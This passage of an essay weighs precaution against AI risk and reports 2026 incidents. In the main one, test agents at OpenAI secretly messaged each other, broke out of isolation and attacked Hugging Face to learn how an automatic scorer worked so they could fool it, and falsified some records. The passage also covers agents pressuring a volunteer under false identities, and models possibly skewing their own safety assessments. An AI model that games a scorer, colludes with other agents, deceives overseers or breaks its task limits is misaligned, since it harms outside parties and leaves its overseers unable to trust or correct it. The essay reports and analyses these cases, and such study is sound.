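units on average, and banning it for good is worth nothing. If the developers first run a test that always gives the right answer and costs 1 unit, including the benefits lost to the delay, they can launch only if the technology is safe. That is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5. Even a test that missed one dangerous technology in five would leave them with 7.5.

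If they could instead withdraw the technology after losing only 5 units, launching at once would be worth 9.25, and the test would be a waste. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of building on wild land to make the general point that when a choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open is valuable in itself.

Waiting helps only if people learn or fix something in the meantime. In the example, a pause with no test would lose a unit and leave the developers facing the same gamble.

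Anthropic has chosen a partial measure of this kind. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great.

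Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei estimated that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Whether the delay is worth losing that much of the lead depends on what those employees find and fix.

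### Precaution and its critics

The case for precaution is strongest when nobody could recover from the harm. People usually learn about dangers by getting hurt, and they can't learn about extinction that way. Small risks also add up when people keep taking them. A civilisation with a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Nassim Taleb and four colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work for harms that could spread everywhere and be permanent.

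The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of bliss. He thought that imagining a terrible future helps people discover what they value, and that serious science fiction, such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, can help them do this.

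Jonas may be right that a story can show people what they would hate to lose, but they can't learn from it how likely they are to lose it. If they treat the possible loss as infinite, the threshold in the formula drops to zero, and any frightening story justifies any measure. The same reasoning can even justify opposite measures, because AI might some day kill everyone but might also help stop an engineered plague that would otherwise do so.

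The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. For example, a government that requires long trials for a new drug protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for a drug that works. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice the risks that come easily to mind and overlook the rest. A robot army comes to mind more easily than patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier.

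Sunstein still accepts special care against catastrophic and irreversible harms, provided that people also weigh the downsides of that care. His objection to precaution is therefore strong against a demand that developers prove AI safe before anyone may use it, but much weaker against a six-week delay or a compulsory test.

### "What is the testable hypothesis?"

Even a careful calculation needs a value for *p*. Andreessen complained in 2023 that people who warned of extinction had no scientific way to supply one. He asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He said they mostly replied that nobody could prove extinction wouldn't happen.

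His complaint about that reply is fair, because the same reply could be given about any imaginable disaster. Nobody can test the whole claim directly, but people can test parts of it, much as engineers judge a bridge's design before any collapse by loading its parts and seeing which ones bend.

Researchers can test for the steps that would lead to a disaster. They can check whether an AI system breaks a rule when that helps it finish a task, can get out of a closed test environment, or hides what it has done, and whether its operators notice and can stop it. They can't yet test whether such a system could go on to overpower humanity, so that part of the estimate still depends on argument.

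One testable hypothesis is that capable AI agents, given a hard task and a limit, will sometimes break the limit to finish. Researchers would have evidence against it if they ran many trials and saw no breaches. But if the true rate is 1 in 100, there is still about a 5 percent chance of seeing no breach in 300 trials. At that rate, a company that starts tens of thousands of agents should expect hundreds of breaches.

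Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports on July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary products.

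Researchers also need to agree on what to count. In October 2026, three American agencies defined a *control incident* as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither its operator nor an attacker told it to.

Counts of news reports are less reliable than counts of test runs. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that tracks reported incidents, counted a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. News of an attack by AI agents spread worldwide during that period, so more people may have been looking for incidents and reporting them.

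### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Each agent, a running copy of a model with its own task, was meant to work alone and without internet access.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

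Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI lists the agents' persistence with such tasks among the causes of the incident, along with *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a good score by means its developers didn't intend.

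Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. This explanation differs from the earlier account in Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass.

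Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had also expected to find stolen answer keys (Cotra, 2026). That simpler explanation has persisted. Hindustan Times still opened its November article with the search for an answer key, and OpenAI's own summary lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. A machine that cheats on a test makes a better story than one that breaks into a company to study how the test is marked, but people who want to prevent the next attack need to know which one happened.

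### Goals without malice

Andreessen supported his claim that AI has no goals by comparing it to a toaster, which will never come alive. If having a goal means caring about something, the attack doesn't refute him, because the investigators read what the agents wrote as they reasoned, and that can't show whether the agents felt anything.

Unlike a toaster, the agents kept working towards a result for days, divided the work among themselves and tried new methods when the old ones failed. A system that does this has a goal in the sense that matters to the people whose computers it attacks. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack or knew it was under way, which also counts against Andreessen's claim that AI is "controlled by people".

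The attack doesn't fit the films' machine villain either. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The goal began as a task OpenAI had set, and the agents showed no hatred of anyone. Some refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

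The sorcerer's pestle comes closer, but it doesn't recruit other pestles or hide anything. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications seemed to be small tests of a way to deceive the scorer, though the same trick could have deceived a person. Someone watching only for malice could miss such deception.

The attack is strong evidence that current agents can break important limits in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done anything worse, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They also had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and it made mistakes. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall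 by a factor of more than 100.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) bears on Andreessen's question about the danger zone, because it describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what that meant. Its security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. With hindsight, OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but somebody would still have had to respond.

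### A rating of "low"

Other developers had similar incidents in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta had each disclosed that their models broke into outside companies during tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and said these cases had done minimal harm.

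These disclosures changed at least one official estimate. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report released with the model, repeated the company's view that its most capable public model posed a "very low" alignment risk. On 1 September, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". It gave the recent incidents as the reason, so the change reflected new test results rather than the same old films and myths. Three weeks later, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

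A rating of "low" can't go into the formula above because it isn't a number, but outsiders can examine the separate claims it rests on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the rating could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and so behave better in them than elsewhere.

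Anthropic also benefits from a reassuring rating of its own products, so outside checks matter. In October, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the misalignment section. They called their review relatively lightweight, based it only on Anthropic's internal report, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up METR as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

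An earlier critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argued that some of the card's reassurances went further than the evidence, partly because Anthropic had used similar AI models to judge the one under test. Anthropic has since conceded some of this. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company told American financial regulators in an October filing that a model able to influence its own assessment could make that assessment too favourable. The article gives no figure for the risk. In the same filing, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models in its own break-ins pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

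Companies can also set a danger line in advance. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI, people have less time to find faults in each new model. In September, Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had estimated the speed-up inside the company with a newer internal model at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low, but argued that Anthropic couldn't confidently say it was below the line. Measurements like this can help answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone, but they may be too imprecise to settle the argument.

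Experts who have seen much the same evidence still disagree widely. According to Hindustan Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He doesn't necessarily contradict his employer, because "low" describes its current models and his estimate covers models that nobody has built yet. Tests of current models can inform such a forecast, but forecasters also have to judge how quickly capabilities will grow and whether safeguards will keep up.

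Cotra is alarmed too. Writing in a personal capacity at the end of August 2026, she predicted that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most capable agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. Evaluators can test for that ability under controlled conditions, and if the best agents clearly fail then, she will have been wrong about how fast the danger is growing.
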